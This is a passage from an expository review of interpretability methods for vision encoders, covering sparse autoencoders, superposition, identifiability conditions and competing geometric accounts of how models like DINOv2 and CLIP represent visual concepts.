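However, edges are much simpler than objects such as cups or people. A patch of 16 pixels rarely contains a whole object, and the method can only add up fixed pixel patterns. If a cup moves a few pixels or turns, its image requires different patterns, so no single pattern can represent the cup. Olshausen and Field did not explain the later stages of the visual system, where neurons respond in highly nonlinear ways. A trained encoder also applies nonlinear steps, so later researchers have looked for concepts among the directions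 of its embeddings.

### Directions from labels and directions from sparsity

With enough labels, one can build a set of directions without a search. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, took 660 kinds of object and part from Broden, a collection of images with pixels labelled by people. They trained a linear classifier to detect each kind from the embedding at one location in the image. Each classifier has a direction in embedding space, and together these directions form the basis. Mean average precision, which is 1 for perfect detection, ranged from 0.625 to 0.804 depending on the network.

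Zhou and colleagues then split a network's score for an image among the labelled directions, adding one concept at a time and choosing the one that most reduced the unexplained part. In one picture of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, but 40.2% was not assigned to any label. For a topiary garden, the unlabelled remainder was 46%, and the labelled part included "tail" and "sheep". These remainders are large partly because each explanation uses only a few concepts, but they still suggest that a long list of human labels can miss much of what a network uses.

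Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, looked for such directions without labels. They started from the observation that good labelled directions give sparse responses. A patch of a red car, for example, should activate the detectors for "car" and "red" but not those for "plane", "sky" or "white". Searching for directions that respond sparsely might therefore find good ones without labels.

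Their program rotates the axes of the embedding space and gives each axis a threshold. A patch's response $y_i$ on axis $i$ is close to 1 if the patch lies well beyond the threshold and close to 0 if it falls well short. Dividing each response by their total gives shares $q_i$, and the program tries to minimise the entropy

$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

which is 0 if only one axis responds and 1 if two respond equally. Low entropy alone isn't enough. The shares can be concentrated even when every response is close to 0, and one axis could respond to every patch while the others stay idle. Two more terms in the loss therefore push the strongest response towards 1 and penalise idle axes. A fourth favours a wide margin between a yes and a no.

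Doumanoglou and colleagues tested four networks trained to classify labelled objects or scenes. They matched each axis to the Broden concept it outlined best and measured the overlap by intersection over union. One score adds up the overlaps of all axes, and the other counts each concept only once, using the axis that overlaps it most. The rotated axes had a higher total than the original axes in all four networks. When each concept counted only once, they scored clearly higher for ResNet18, but only the same or slightly higher for VGG16, depending on the settings. Without the penalty on idle axes, the rotated axes' total fell well below that of the original axes.

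They also trained 660 labelled directions with Zhou and colleagues' method. The rotated axes had a higher total than these directions but scored much lower when each concept counted only once, probably because several axes matched the same concept. If ten axes each outline the sky with an overlap of 0.3, they add 3 to the total but only 0.3 to the score without repeats. For VGG16, even the original axes had a higher total than the labelled directions, so the total is a poor guide to how good a concept basis is.

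A rotation can also find no more axes than there are dimensions, 512 in these networks, and it keeps them at right angles. Doumanoglou and colleagues defend the right angles by reporting that the labelled directions were 86 to 88 degrees apart on average. This is weak evidence, because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always within about 5 degrees of perpendicular. One pair of labelled directions was only 45.5 degrees apart. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't handle concepts that go together, such as a car and its wheels. The search for axes used no human labels, but the networks had learned from them.

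### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning removes both restrictions, since it allows more atoms than dimensions and lets them lie at any angle. It still assumes that concepts are directions, which some researchers doubt. The assumption that embeddings are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions from a large set is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The objective closely resembles the one for image patches, with embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in place of pixels:

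$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\|a_j - Dz_j\|^2 + \lambda\|z_j\|_1\Big).$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, $z_j$ lists the weights for embedding $j$, and $\|z_j\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. Each atom has length 1, because otherwise making the atoms long and the weights tiny would avoid the penalty.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) calls a code overcomplete if it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements then overlap, and many different sums can produce the same input. Encouraging sparsity selects the elements needed for each input.

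Minimising the objective directly requires a separate search for the weights of every embedding, which is slow for millions of patches. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with a trained guess. The popular TopK version repeats four steps:

1. Encode: subtract a learned offset $b$ from the embedding and multiply by a matrix $W$, which gives one score per atom, $u = W(a - b)$.
2. Select: keep the $k$ largest scores as the weights $z$ and set the rest to zero.
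3. Rebuild: compute $\hat a = Dz + b$.
4. Update: measure the error $\|a - \hat a\|^2$ and adjust $W$, $D$ and $b$ slightly to reduce it.

If the atoms are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, there is no offset, and each score is the embedding's projection onto an atom, then the embedding $(3,1)$ has scores of 3, 1 and 2.83. With $k = 1$, the program keeps the first atom and rebuilds $(3,0)$, a squared error of 1. With $k = 2$, it keeps the first and third atoms and rebuilds $(3,0) + (2,2) = (5,2)$, a squared error of 5. The error grows because these two atoms overlap, so their scores count part of the embedding twice. Weights of 2 and $\sqrt2$ would rebuild the embedding exactly.

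Training reduces such errors, but with a large dictionary one matrix generally can't find the best weights for every embedding. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ran the encoding step five times, each time using the weights from the previous pass. This reduced the reconstruction error on DINOv2 from 0.237 to 0.191 in otherwise similar models. Their training also includes a loss term to stop atoms from going permanently unused.

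### Choosing the dictionary size and the number of active atoms

Researchers choose very different values for both settings. For DINOv2 embeddings of 768 numbers, Fel and colleagues used 32,000 atoms with about eight active, while Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 atoms with 40 active. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes dictionaries of 16,384 atoms for DINOv3, each learned from 100 million patches. Its autoencoders have no fixed $k$ and set negative scores to zero, and the researchers tried a range of penalties on activity.

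If $k$ is too small, atoms tend to blend concepts. Suppose "sand" is the direction $(1,0)$, "wet" is $(0,1)$, and a patch of wet sand has the embedding $(1,1)$. With $k = 1$, either pure atom leaves half of the embedding's squared length unexplained, while the mixed atom $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ explains all of it. If most of the sand in the photographs is wet, a small dictionary will have lower error with the mixed atom. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off. At a fixed $k$, the dictionary with the lowest error may be one whose atoms each respond to several unrelated things.

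If $k$ is too large, sparsity no longer helps select a particular dictionary. Almost any 768 atoms can rebuild any embedding of 768 numbers if all of them can be used with positive or negative weights, so a good fit would not be evidence about concepts. Even a much smaller $k$ may allow surplus atoms to fit noise.

As with the number of clusters, too few atoms in the dictionary merge concepts and too many split them. A large dictionary can also contain unused atoms. Most SAEs allow only positive weights, so opposites such as "brighter" and "darker" need separate atoms. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many pairs of nearly opposite atoms in trained dictionaries.

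*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares settings for DINOv3 and BiomedParse, an encoder trained on medical images. The best-ranked dictionaries had four levels, ranging from 128 to 8,192 atoms. For DINOv3, the top setting allowed 5, 10, 20 and 40 active atoms at the four levels. It ranked first for monosemanticity, the similarity among images that activate the same atom, but eleventh for preserving performance on medical tasks. BiomedParse's top setting allowed four times as many active atoms and ranked second for monosemanticity and third for preserving performance. The best number of active atoms, $k$, therefore depends on the encoder and on what the atoms are used for.

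### When sparsity makes the answer unique

An embedding may have more than one sparse code even when the dictionary is fixed. For example, a dictionary could contain the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. If every embedding uses only one atom, its direction identifies that atom, because no two atoms are parallel. If embeddings can use two, then $(1,1)$ is both the sum of the first two atoms and $\sqrt2$ times the third. Choosing the code with fewer atoms resolves that case but not $(3,1)$, which is 3 times the first atom plus the second, and also 2 times the first plus $\sqrt2$ times the third, so both codes use two atoms.

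The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, which means that some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero. Any two of the three atoms are independent, but the first plus the second minus $\sqrt2$ times the third is zero, so the spark is 3. If

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2s,$$

every code with at most $s$ atoms is unique. To see why, suppose two different codes of that size gave the same embedding. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2s$ atoms equal to zero, which the condition rules out. In the example, $3 > 2$, so one-atom codes are unique, but two-atom codes would need a spark above 4.

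In 768 dimensions, the spark can be as high as 769, far more than codes with eight or even 40 active atoms require, but a single pair of exactly opposite atoms would reduce it to 2. Checking that the spark is high enough for codes of eight atoms would mean testing every group of 16, and a dictionary of 32,000 atoms has about $6 \times 10^{58}$ such groups.

A high spark also doesn't rule out near misses. Autoencoders don't rebuild real embeddings exactly, so a very different code might fit almost as well. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property:

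$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. If $\delta$ is small, codes that differ clearly also rebuild clearly different embeddings. To make this practical, the researchers require it only for combinations of atoms that arise from the data. They also prove that without such a condition there are dictionaries for which a second encoder is just as accurate as the first but activates different atoms on some inputs. Agreement on the dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on which concepts a patch shows.

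Showing that the data allow only one dictionary is harder. If each embedding in the plane uses just one of the three atoms, the points lie on three lines, and we can identify the atoms from those lines. If embeddings can use any two atoms in any amounts, the points fill the plane, and any two directions that aren't parallel can rebuild all of them.

Squires and Ravikumar derive a classic theorem for the general case. The data determine the dictionary, up to order and scale, if every embedding is an exact sum of at most $s$ atoms, the spark is above $2s$, and every combination of $s$ atoms can occur with any weights. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy the last condition, since a patch rarely shows both a ceiling and the open sea. Ordinary SAEs do not enforce a minimum spark, so they lack this guarantee.

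Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version that doesn't require every combination. Each atom must occur in several combinations, no two atoms may always occur together, and the weights within each combination must vary enough. If two autoencoders also satisfy the practical version of the isometry condition and have low error, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree. In practice, separate training runs often disagree.

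### What the atoms of image encoders respond to

Besides atoms for objects, Fel and colleagues found the "Elsewhere", boundary and position concepts in DINOv2, and three families of atoms used for estimating depth from a single picture. These three families correspond to depth cues already known from visual neuroscience. This is encouraging for the same reason as the match with simple cells, since nobody trained the dictionary on depth cues. But it is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose these atoms by their use in a depth task and then interpreted them.

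Atoms can also cover a concept incompletely. Mencattini and colleagues show DINOv2 atoms for grass, ceilings, staircases and paintings that are inactive in parts of the area they should cover, with different atoms active on neighbouring patches. They attribute this partly to the training objective, which treats every patch separately. Rearranging the patches of an image leaves the total loss unchanged, so covering a lawn with one atom has no advantage over covering it with scattered pieces of five. But the patches aren't independent, since a patch's neighbours explain more of its embedding than the same number of random patches from the same image do.

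Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits the weights of each patch $i$ into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part $r_i$. It adds a penalty that grows with $\|s_i - s_j\|^2$ for neighbouring patches $i$ and $j$, which favours atoms that cover whole regions. The local part can represent boundaries and small objects. On artificial data with known atoms, Spatial-SAE recovered them better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, it produced more coherent atoms with all four types of SAE tested, but it rebuilt fine detail less accurately.

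The artificial data favoured the method, because Mencattini and colleagues generated it from the same combination of smooth and local parts that the method assumes. Spatial-SAE also reintroduces SegDiscover's assumption that concepts tend to occupy connected areas. This is reasonable for concepts such as lawns, but it means region-shaped atoms are partly a result of the training objective, so they can't count as evidence that natural concepts are regions.

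Most of the usual checks on atoms don't measure whether people can understand them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several such checks on DINOv2 and other encoders, including reconstruction error, sparsity, similarity among atoms and monosemanticity. They added a test based on language:

1. A captioning model describes each part of an image.
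2. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate an atom, along with the atom's activity in each part, and proposes what the atom responds to.
3. A language model uses this explanation to predict the atom's activity in ten other images, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

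A user study supported this score as a measure of interpretability. The standard measures didn't correlate with the score or with each other, so people may not be able to understand a dictionary even if it is accurate and sparse. But when the goal is to find concepts that don't depend on human labels, a low score isn't necessarily a failure. An atom for rippled light could score badly because the captions only mention water.

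Monosemanticity scores are also difficult to compare between encoders. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports inflated scores for encoders whose embeddings lie in a narrow range of directions. Even unrelated images have similar embeddings in these encoders, so an atom that responds to a random mixture can look consistent. In the medical study, atoms scored between 0.356 and 0.714 for DINOv3 and between 0.036 and 0.394 for BiomedParse. Some of that gap may come from the encoders' geometry. A network with random weights scored between 0.038 and 0.202, so BiomedParse's worst settings did no better than random weights.

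Deleting atoms is a more direct test of whether they matter. *Measuring Monosemanticity* trains a linear classifier on the atoms' activity, finds the atoms with the largest weights for a class, and removes them. This tests whether the classifier needs those atoms, regardless of how they look to people.

By contrast, the medical study kept only a few atoms. With ten, it recovered 82.4% of the full DINOv3 embedding's ROC-AUC, a measure of classification on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. This percentage overstates how well the atoms perform, since guessing alone would recover at least half of the full embedding's score. If the full embedding scored 0.90, for example, the ten atoms would score about 0.74 and achieve only about 60% of the full embedding's improvement over guessing.

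## Arguments over whether visual concepts form a basis at all

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions for any embeddings it receives, so the list alone can't show that an encoder stores concepts as directions. Researchers disagree about whether any directions in a network are special, and about whether to look for directions at all.

### Do a network's own axes mean anything?

The obvious candidates for special directions are the axes of a network's individual units, or neurons. Researchers used to interpret a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. These are the images $x$ with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the activations in a layer and $e_i$ is the axis of unit $i$. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) replaced $e_i$ with a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits,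 the top images for a random direction still seemed to share something, such as a round stroke at the upper right. The top photographs for random directions in AlexNet, an image classifier, also seemed to share something. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in its axes.

If all directions were equally meaningful, no set of them could be more natural than another. But the evidence that they are equally meaningful was a few rows of images judged by eye, and it is easy to see a common theme in ten digits. The test also covered only the images at the extreme end of each direction.

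Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they marked the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these areas with the pixels that humans had labelled for each concept in the Broden dataset. A unit counted as a detector if its overlap with some concept (intersection over union) exceeded 0.04. They then randomly rotated the axes of the layer's activation space and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller falls.

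The rotation destroys no information. If $f$ is the network up to this layer and $g$ is the rest, a new network can take the rotated activations $r = Qf(x)$ and undo the rotation,

$$g'(r) = g(Q^\top r),$$

so its answers are exactly the same. Accuracy therefore can't explain why the original axes line up with so many labelled concepts. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop after rotation in two networks.

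The two findings are compatible, because the top images for a random direction can look alike even if the direction doesn't outline any labelled concept across the whole dataset. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since a unit that marks as many pixels as the concept covers passes if about 8% of them are correct. However, Bau and colleagues report that comparisons between networks came out the same with other thresholds.

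The result is less informative about concepts that don't depend on human labels, because an axis that responds to something unnamed scores nothing and the network had learned from human scene labels. Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors but few object detectors in AlexNets trained on self-supervised tasks. One that had learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. These networks were small by current standards, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in both supervised and unsupervised models.

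Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, barely changed accuracy (50.5% against 50.0%) but made the units much less interpretable. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate freely during training. A natural set of concepts shouldn't depend on such a training detail, so unit axes are at best a clue to where the concepts are.

### How many concepts can share a space

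*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes another neuron like the one that responds to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. The synthetic image that activated it most strongly was a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Nelson Elhage and colleagues offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022): a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time.

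Take three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only the first concept is present, projecting the embedding onto the three directions gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Setting negative values to zero, as many networks do, recovers the right answer. If the first two are present, the projections are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both concepts appear at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the embedding is zero.

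Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often concepts occur together. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of patches, only about 1% of the patches with at least one concept have more than one. If each instead occurs in half of all patches, 57% do.

A larger space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. If we chose 32,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions, even the closest pair would probably be more than 75 degrees apart. Superposition therefore removes one objection to a large concept basis, and it explains how individual units can be confusing even when the concepts are clear. But this doesn't show that real encoders use superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the toy model assumes there are more concepts than neurons. Elhage and colleagues also note that the same activations may have several possible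 reconstructions if concepts are less sparse than superposition requires.

Interventions provide more direct evidence from real image encoders. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025), one atom responds to blue feathers on the wing of a blue jay. Suppressing activity along that atom's direction made a classifier less likely to predict species with blue feathers, which is the effect its top images suggest. To show that the direction is special, one would also have to suppress many nearby directions by the same amount and find that their effects are less specific.

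### A "fairly natural ontology" in CLIP

The LessWrong post *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating, and Controlling CLIP With Sparse Autoencoders* reports that groups of CLIP features seem to cut images into a "fairly natural ontology" of parts that people can understand. Its autoencoder has 81,920 features for embeddings of 1,280 numbers and was trained on 5 million images. About 60 features are active per image, and about 26% of all features are never active. A program groups the features active in an image by clustering their directions, using as many clusters as it can while each keeps a minimum share of the activity. Editing these groups and feeding the results to image generators changed the pictures in recognisable ways.

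This supports the claim that combinations of directions in CLIP have visible and often meaningful effects. One reader's comment suggests that the features can be more accurate than the names people give them. The reader noted that the big cat in a demonstration was a leopard, not a tiger, and that the generated images had spots or were black but never had stripes.

The evidence for a natural ontology is much weaker. The program groups features separately for each image, so the groups aren't a shared set that could build every image. The researchers chose among training runs by looking at pictures of the features, set the minimum share by hand, and studied images they expected to be interesting. Their stated aim was to find divisions that feel natural to people, and CLIP itself learned from captions. The features account for only 65% of the variance in the embeddings. The post also reports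 that sparser autoencoders produce more generic features, so the level of detail depends partly on the sparsity setting.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in a 2024 forum post against concluding too much from successes like these. There is good evidence for the weak claim that networks represent some concepts as directions. The "strong" feature hypothesis, as he called it, is that such features are all there is to a network, so a complete list would explain it. Smith argued that finding many good features doesn't establish this, because a system can have a tendency without storing it as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example was a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, although its code contains no rule to do so. An image classifier could likewise rely more on texture than on shape without having a direction that represents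 this tendency. The objection applies to explanations of a network, so a list of concepts that left out such tendencies could still describe photographs well.

### Properties that go round in a circle

Some properties don't fit a single direction at all. The tilt of an edge is one, because an edge turned through 180 degrees looks the same as before (ignoring which side is brighter). A natural way to store a tilt of $\varphi$ is as a point on a circle,

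$$(\cos 2\varphi,\ \sin 2\varphi),$$

where vertical and horizontal edges lie on opposite sides.

Suppose a dictionary has eight atoms, evenly spaced round the circle, and can use one per edge. Neighbouring atoms are 45 degrees apart on the circle and represent edges that differ in tilt by 22.5 degrees. If a point lies at an angle $\delta$ from the nearest atom, the best weight leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. When all tilts are equally common, the average error is

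$$\frac{4}{\pi}\int_{-\pi/8}^{\pi/8} \sin^2\delta \; d\delta \approx 0.050.$$

If every atom moves by half a step, the edges that the old atoms matched perfectly become the worst cases, with an error of 0.146, and the old worst cases become perfect matches. The average error stays at 0.050, as it does for every other shift, so the data give no reason to prefer one set of eight over another.

They also give no reason to prefer eight atoms. Sixteen atoms reduce the error to about 0.013, and a dictionary of sixteen evenly spaced atoms is the original set combined with the shifted set. If someone found one set in one network and the other set in another, it would be wrong to conclude that the networks had different concepts.

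Real photographs usually contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, which could favor one set of atoms over another. But that choice would reflect how often people photograph buildings and hold the camera level. In 2024 Liv Gorton reported that sparse autoencoders trained on early layers of the classifier InceptionV1 revealed curve detectors that filled gaps between the orientations of those already known. We would expect this if neurons and atoms sample a continuous range of orientations at somewhat arbitrary points.

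Fel and colleagues found that information about a patch's position in the frame shrinks to a plane in DINOv2's final layers. Their dictionary represents this plane with the "left", "right" and "bottom" concepts, but diagonal axes would describe it just as completely.

Treating the whole circle, or the whole plane, as a single concept can save the idea of a basis. All the shifted sets of atoms lie on the same circle, so the circle may be unique even though the atoms aren't. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, and that sparse coding can still help find multidimensional features. A concept basis would then be a list of shapes of different dimensions, and researchers would have to work out which atoms belong to the same shape.

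### What the autoencoder takes for granted

A sparse autoencoder can also make concepts look like directions when they aren't. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues showed that each autoencoder design builds in an assumption about the geometry of concepts and can miss concepts that don't fit it. For example, three shades of grey might lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A standard ReLU unit is active wherever its score is above zero, which on a line means everywhere to one side of a threshold. It can therefore isolate the lightest or darkest shade, but not the middle one. A unit that measures distance from a prototype at 2 can isolate the middle shade.

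A TopK autoencoder also assumes that every embedding needs the same number of active atoms. A blank patch of sky gets eight, the same as a patch with a wheel, a shadow and wet asphalt. BatchTopK, a variant Fel and colleagues used for DINOv2, relaxes this assumption by sharing out the active atoms across many patches. If two designs return different concepts from the same encoder, one has to ask which design's assumptions fit the embeddings. Reconstruction error alone can't be used to decide this, because a dictionary can approximate a circle closely and still misdescribe it.

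In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks which dictionary best minimises the usual combination of reconstruction error and a penalty on total weight, assuming a perfect encoder and no negative weights. The answer explains why hierarchies cause problems.

Let $d$ and $l$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. A patch of an ordinary dog has the embedding $d$, and a patch of a labrador has the embedding $d + l$. With the atoms $d$ for "dog" and $l$ for "labrador", the labrador needs two weights of 1, for a total of 2. If we replace the second atom with $(d + l)/\sqrt2$, a single weight of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ reconstructs the labrador exactly. A penalty on total weight therefore favours the second dictionary. Its "dog" atom is inactive on labradors, so it represents "dog, but not a labrador", even though both embeddings contain the general dog direction $d$.

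Dorrell derives a general condition that rules out the original pair. For two atoms at an angle $\theta$, let $z_2$ be the second atom's weight on a patch and $m_2$ its average weight over all patches. If each atom is sometimes inactive, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min \frac{z_2}{m_2} - 1,\ \ \max \frac{z_2}{m_2} - 1\right],$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the patches on which the first atom is inactive. Independent concepts such as "sand" and "wet" usually pass. When there is no sand, wetness can still vary from zero to more than twice its average, so the interval includes everything from $-1$ to $1$ and allows any angle. But a labrador never appears without a dog. When "dog" is inactive, $z_2$ is always zero, the interval shrinks to $-1$, and the condition requires $\cos\theta = 1$. The two atoms would have to be identical.

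A dictionary without a hierarchy is therefore no evidence that the encoder lacks one. Other dictionary designs can reveal hierarchies. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports hierarchies that align well with the iNaturalist species taxonomy. *INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder with nested groups of atoms, each of which must reconstruct every CLIP embedding on its own. The smallest group tends to learn general concepts.

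They call one concept the parent of another if at least 75% of the child's activity falls on patches where the parent is also active. For example, "sailboat" is a child of "ship boat". But the rule doesn't distinguish kinds from parts, so a leatherback turtle and a turtle's shell can both be children of "turtle". The nested training encourages a hierarchy, and a different cut-off would produce a different hierarchy. Both studies use encoders trained with captions, so human language may also have influenced the results.

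### Properties that are rarely absent

Dorrell also works out what happens to properties that aren't sparse, such as brightness, which every patch has. Let $x$ be a patch's brightness and $b$ the autoencoder's offset. If reconstruction has to be nearly perfect, the penalty for representing the patch is about $|x - b|$, and the offset that minimizes the total penalty is the median brightness. For the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4, the median is 0 and one atom for "brighter" is enough. For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, so a second atom pointing the opposite way is needed for the values below it. In general, a property that varies along a single line gets one atom if it is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise two opposite ones.

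This might explain some of the nearly opposite pairs that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, such as white and black shirts. They suggest that the encoder uses opposite directions for opposite meanings. But the pairs could come from the autoencoder, because it doesn't allow negative weights. No image experiment seems to have tested which explanation is right, but Dorrell cites a result from the language model Gemma 2, where opposite pairs disappeared when the autoencoder could use negative weights.

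Another of Fel and colleagues' pairs is vertical and horizontal lines. These are also opposite each other on the circle of tilts, so the pair could be two samples from a circle instead of the ends of a straight axis. One could check whether the dictionary has atoms for the two diagonals, and whether those atoms lie in the same plane as the first pair and at right angles to that pair.

With an unlimited number of atoms, the theory predicts that the dictionary will divide the data into rays from the offset and use one atom for each. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on cross-shaped data, it used only four, one per arm. In this case, the data determine the number of concepts. On a circle, however, every point lies on its own ray, and an optimal dictionary keeps adding atoms until every remaining error falls below a limit set by the sparsity penalty, which researchers choose.

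In one practical test on text, Dorrell checked the condition on about 14 million pairs of atoms from an autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2, and found no violations on the training data but some on German text and computer code. The theory covers the version of the objective with a penalty on the weights, whereas the DINOv2 dictionary limits the number of active atoms, so the theory's conclusions about DINOv2 are plausible but unproven.

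### The proposal that DINOv2 mixes prototypes

Fel and colleagues began *Into the Rabbit Hull* by assuming that embeddings are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular directions. They required each of the 32,000 directions, or atoms, to be a weighted average of real embeddings, using 128,000 cluster centres to approximate those embeddings. They calculated each concept's importance to a task as its average activity times its effect on the task's output.

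Recognising objects (where the "Elsewhere" concepts matter) used more of the dictionary than dividing images into labelled areas (where outlines matter) or estimating depth. The researchers removed particular cues from images, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded which depth concepts changed. They found three families of depth concepts, which respond to perspective lines, shadows, and sudden changes in fine detail respectively. In a later summary, Fel and colleagues say most depth concepts respond to a mixture of cues and only some are selective. The 100 most important concepts for each task were more alike than random concepts and lay mostly within a few dimensions.

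Several findings didn't fit the starting assumption. Many atoms formed tight clusters instead of spreading out, and the position concepts were active everywhere. The patches of a single image lay on a connected, low-dimensional shape even after the researchers removed information about position. The method may partly explain these findings. Fel and colleagues point out that embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so an autoencoder that minimises error will place more atoms along the directions that vary most.

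They propose instead that an embedding is a sum of mixtures:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for each } i \in S.$$

Each group $i$ contains prototypes $a_{ij}$, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use. A patch of fur might combine a position near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours, and near "fluffy" among textures. Within a group, the weights must sum to 1, so a patch can be between brown and white, but there is a limit to how brown it can be. This is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum, the mathematical term for adding shapes together. It also draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as regions where everything between two members is also a member.

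DINOv2's architecture makes the idea plausible. Its attention heads, the components that pass information between patches, each output a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, and the network adds these outputs together. But the vectors come from the patches of the current image, so the architecture alone doesn't provide a fixed "rabbit" or "brown" prototype that all images share.

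Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary, and each part has another possible explanation:

- Straight lines between two embeddings quickly leave the region where real embeddings lie, while paths through neighbouring embeddings stay close to it. Any curved surface would give the same result, and a path made of short steps between real embeddings will stay near them almost by construction.
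- About ten prototypes per image rebuilt the patches as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. However, the prototypes were fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all images.
- Prototypes formed groups that tended to be active together. This fits the proposal, but ordinary concepts that often occur together, such as sand and sea, could produce similar groups.

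If the proposal is right, it undermines the idea of a unique basis more than superposition does. Fel and colleagues prove that the region occupied by the embeddings generally doesn't determine the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one upside down relative to the other, so every point in it is a mixture of three prototypes plus another mixture of three. The same hexagon is also the sum of three line segments, which would mean three properties with two extremes each, so the region alone doesn't show whether there are two properties or three.

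The density of embeddings in the region might help to choose between such descriptions, but only with further assumptions about how the mixtures vary. Fel and colleagues suggest recovering the groups from attention weights and earlier layers. This could well work for explaining DINOv2, but it would not settle whether the groups belong to the visual world, since a network with different attention heads might divide the same hexagon differently.

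### Observations that would tell the proposals apart

The proposals make different predictions about what happens when one property changes and everything else stays the same.

| Observation | Separate directions | Curved surfaces | Mixtures of prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one property smoothly | the embedding moves along a straight line | it follows a smooth curve or sheet | it moves in straight or flat pieces between corners |
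| Adding more atoms or prototypes | error stops falling once each concept has an atom | error keeps falling as atoms divide the curve more finely | error stops falling once each corner has a prototype, if the method allows mixtures |
| Pushing an embedding further the same way | the property keeps getting stronger | the embedding leaves the curve | the property stops getting stronger at the prototype |

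Pushing is the least reliable of these tests. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling the activations in one layer can switch neurons in later layers on or off. The effect of a push could therefore level off or reverse even if the concept is a direction.

Edges would make a good test of the first prediction. One could draw an edge at every tilt from 0 to 179 degrees, with many contrasts and backgrounds, and average DINOv2's embeddings at each tilt. A smooth closed loop would favour a curved surface. A polygon with corners at the same few tilts on every background would favour prototypes. Embeddings that gathered along a few fixed lines and jumped between them would favour separate directions. Because a polygon with enough corners looks like a circle, one should also check how well each description predicts tilts left out when fitting it.

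Whether visual concepts form a basis may well depend on the property. Tilt could form a circle and position could form a plane, while motion blur might be a single direction with a natural zero. An autoencoder built around one geometry for all of them would then describe some correctly and divide others at arbitrary points.

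## Whether repeated runs return the same concepts

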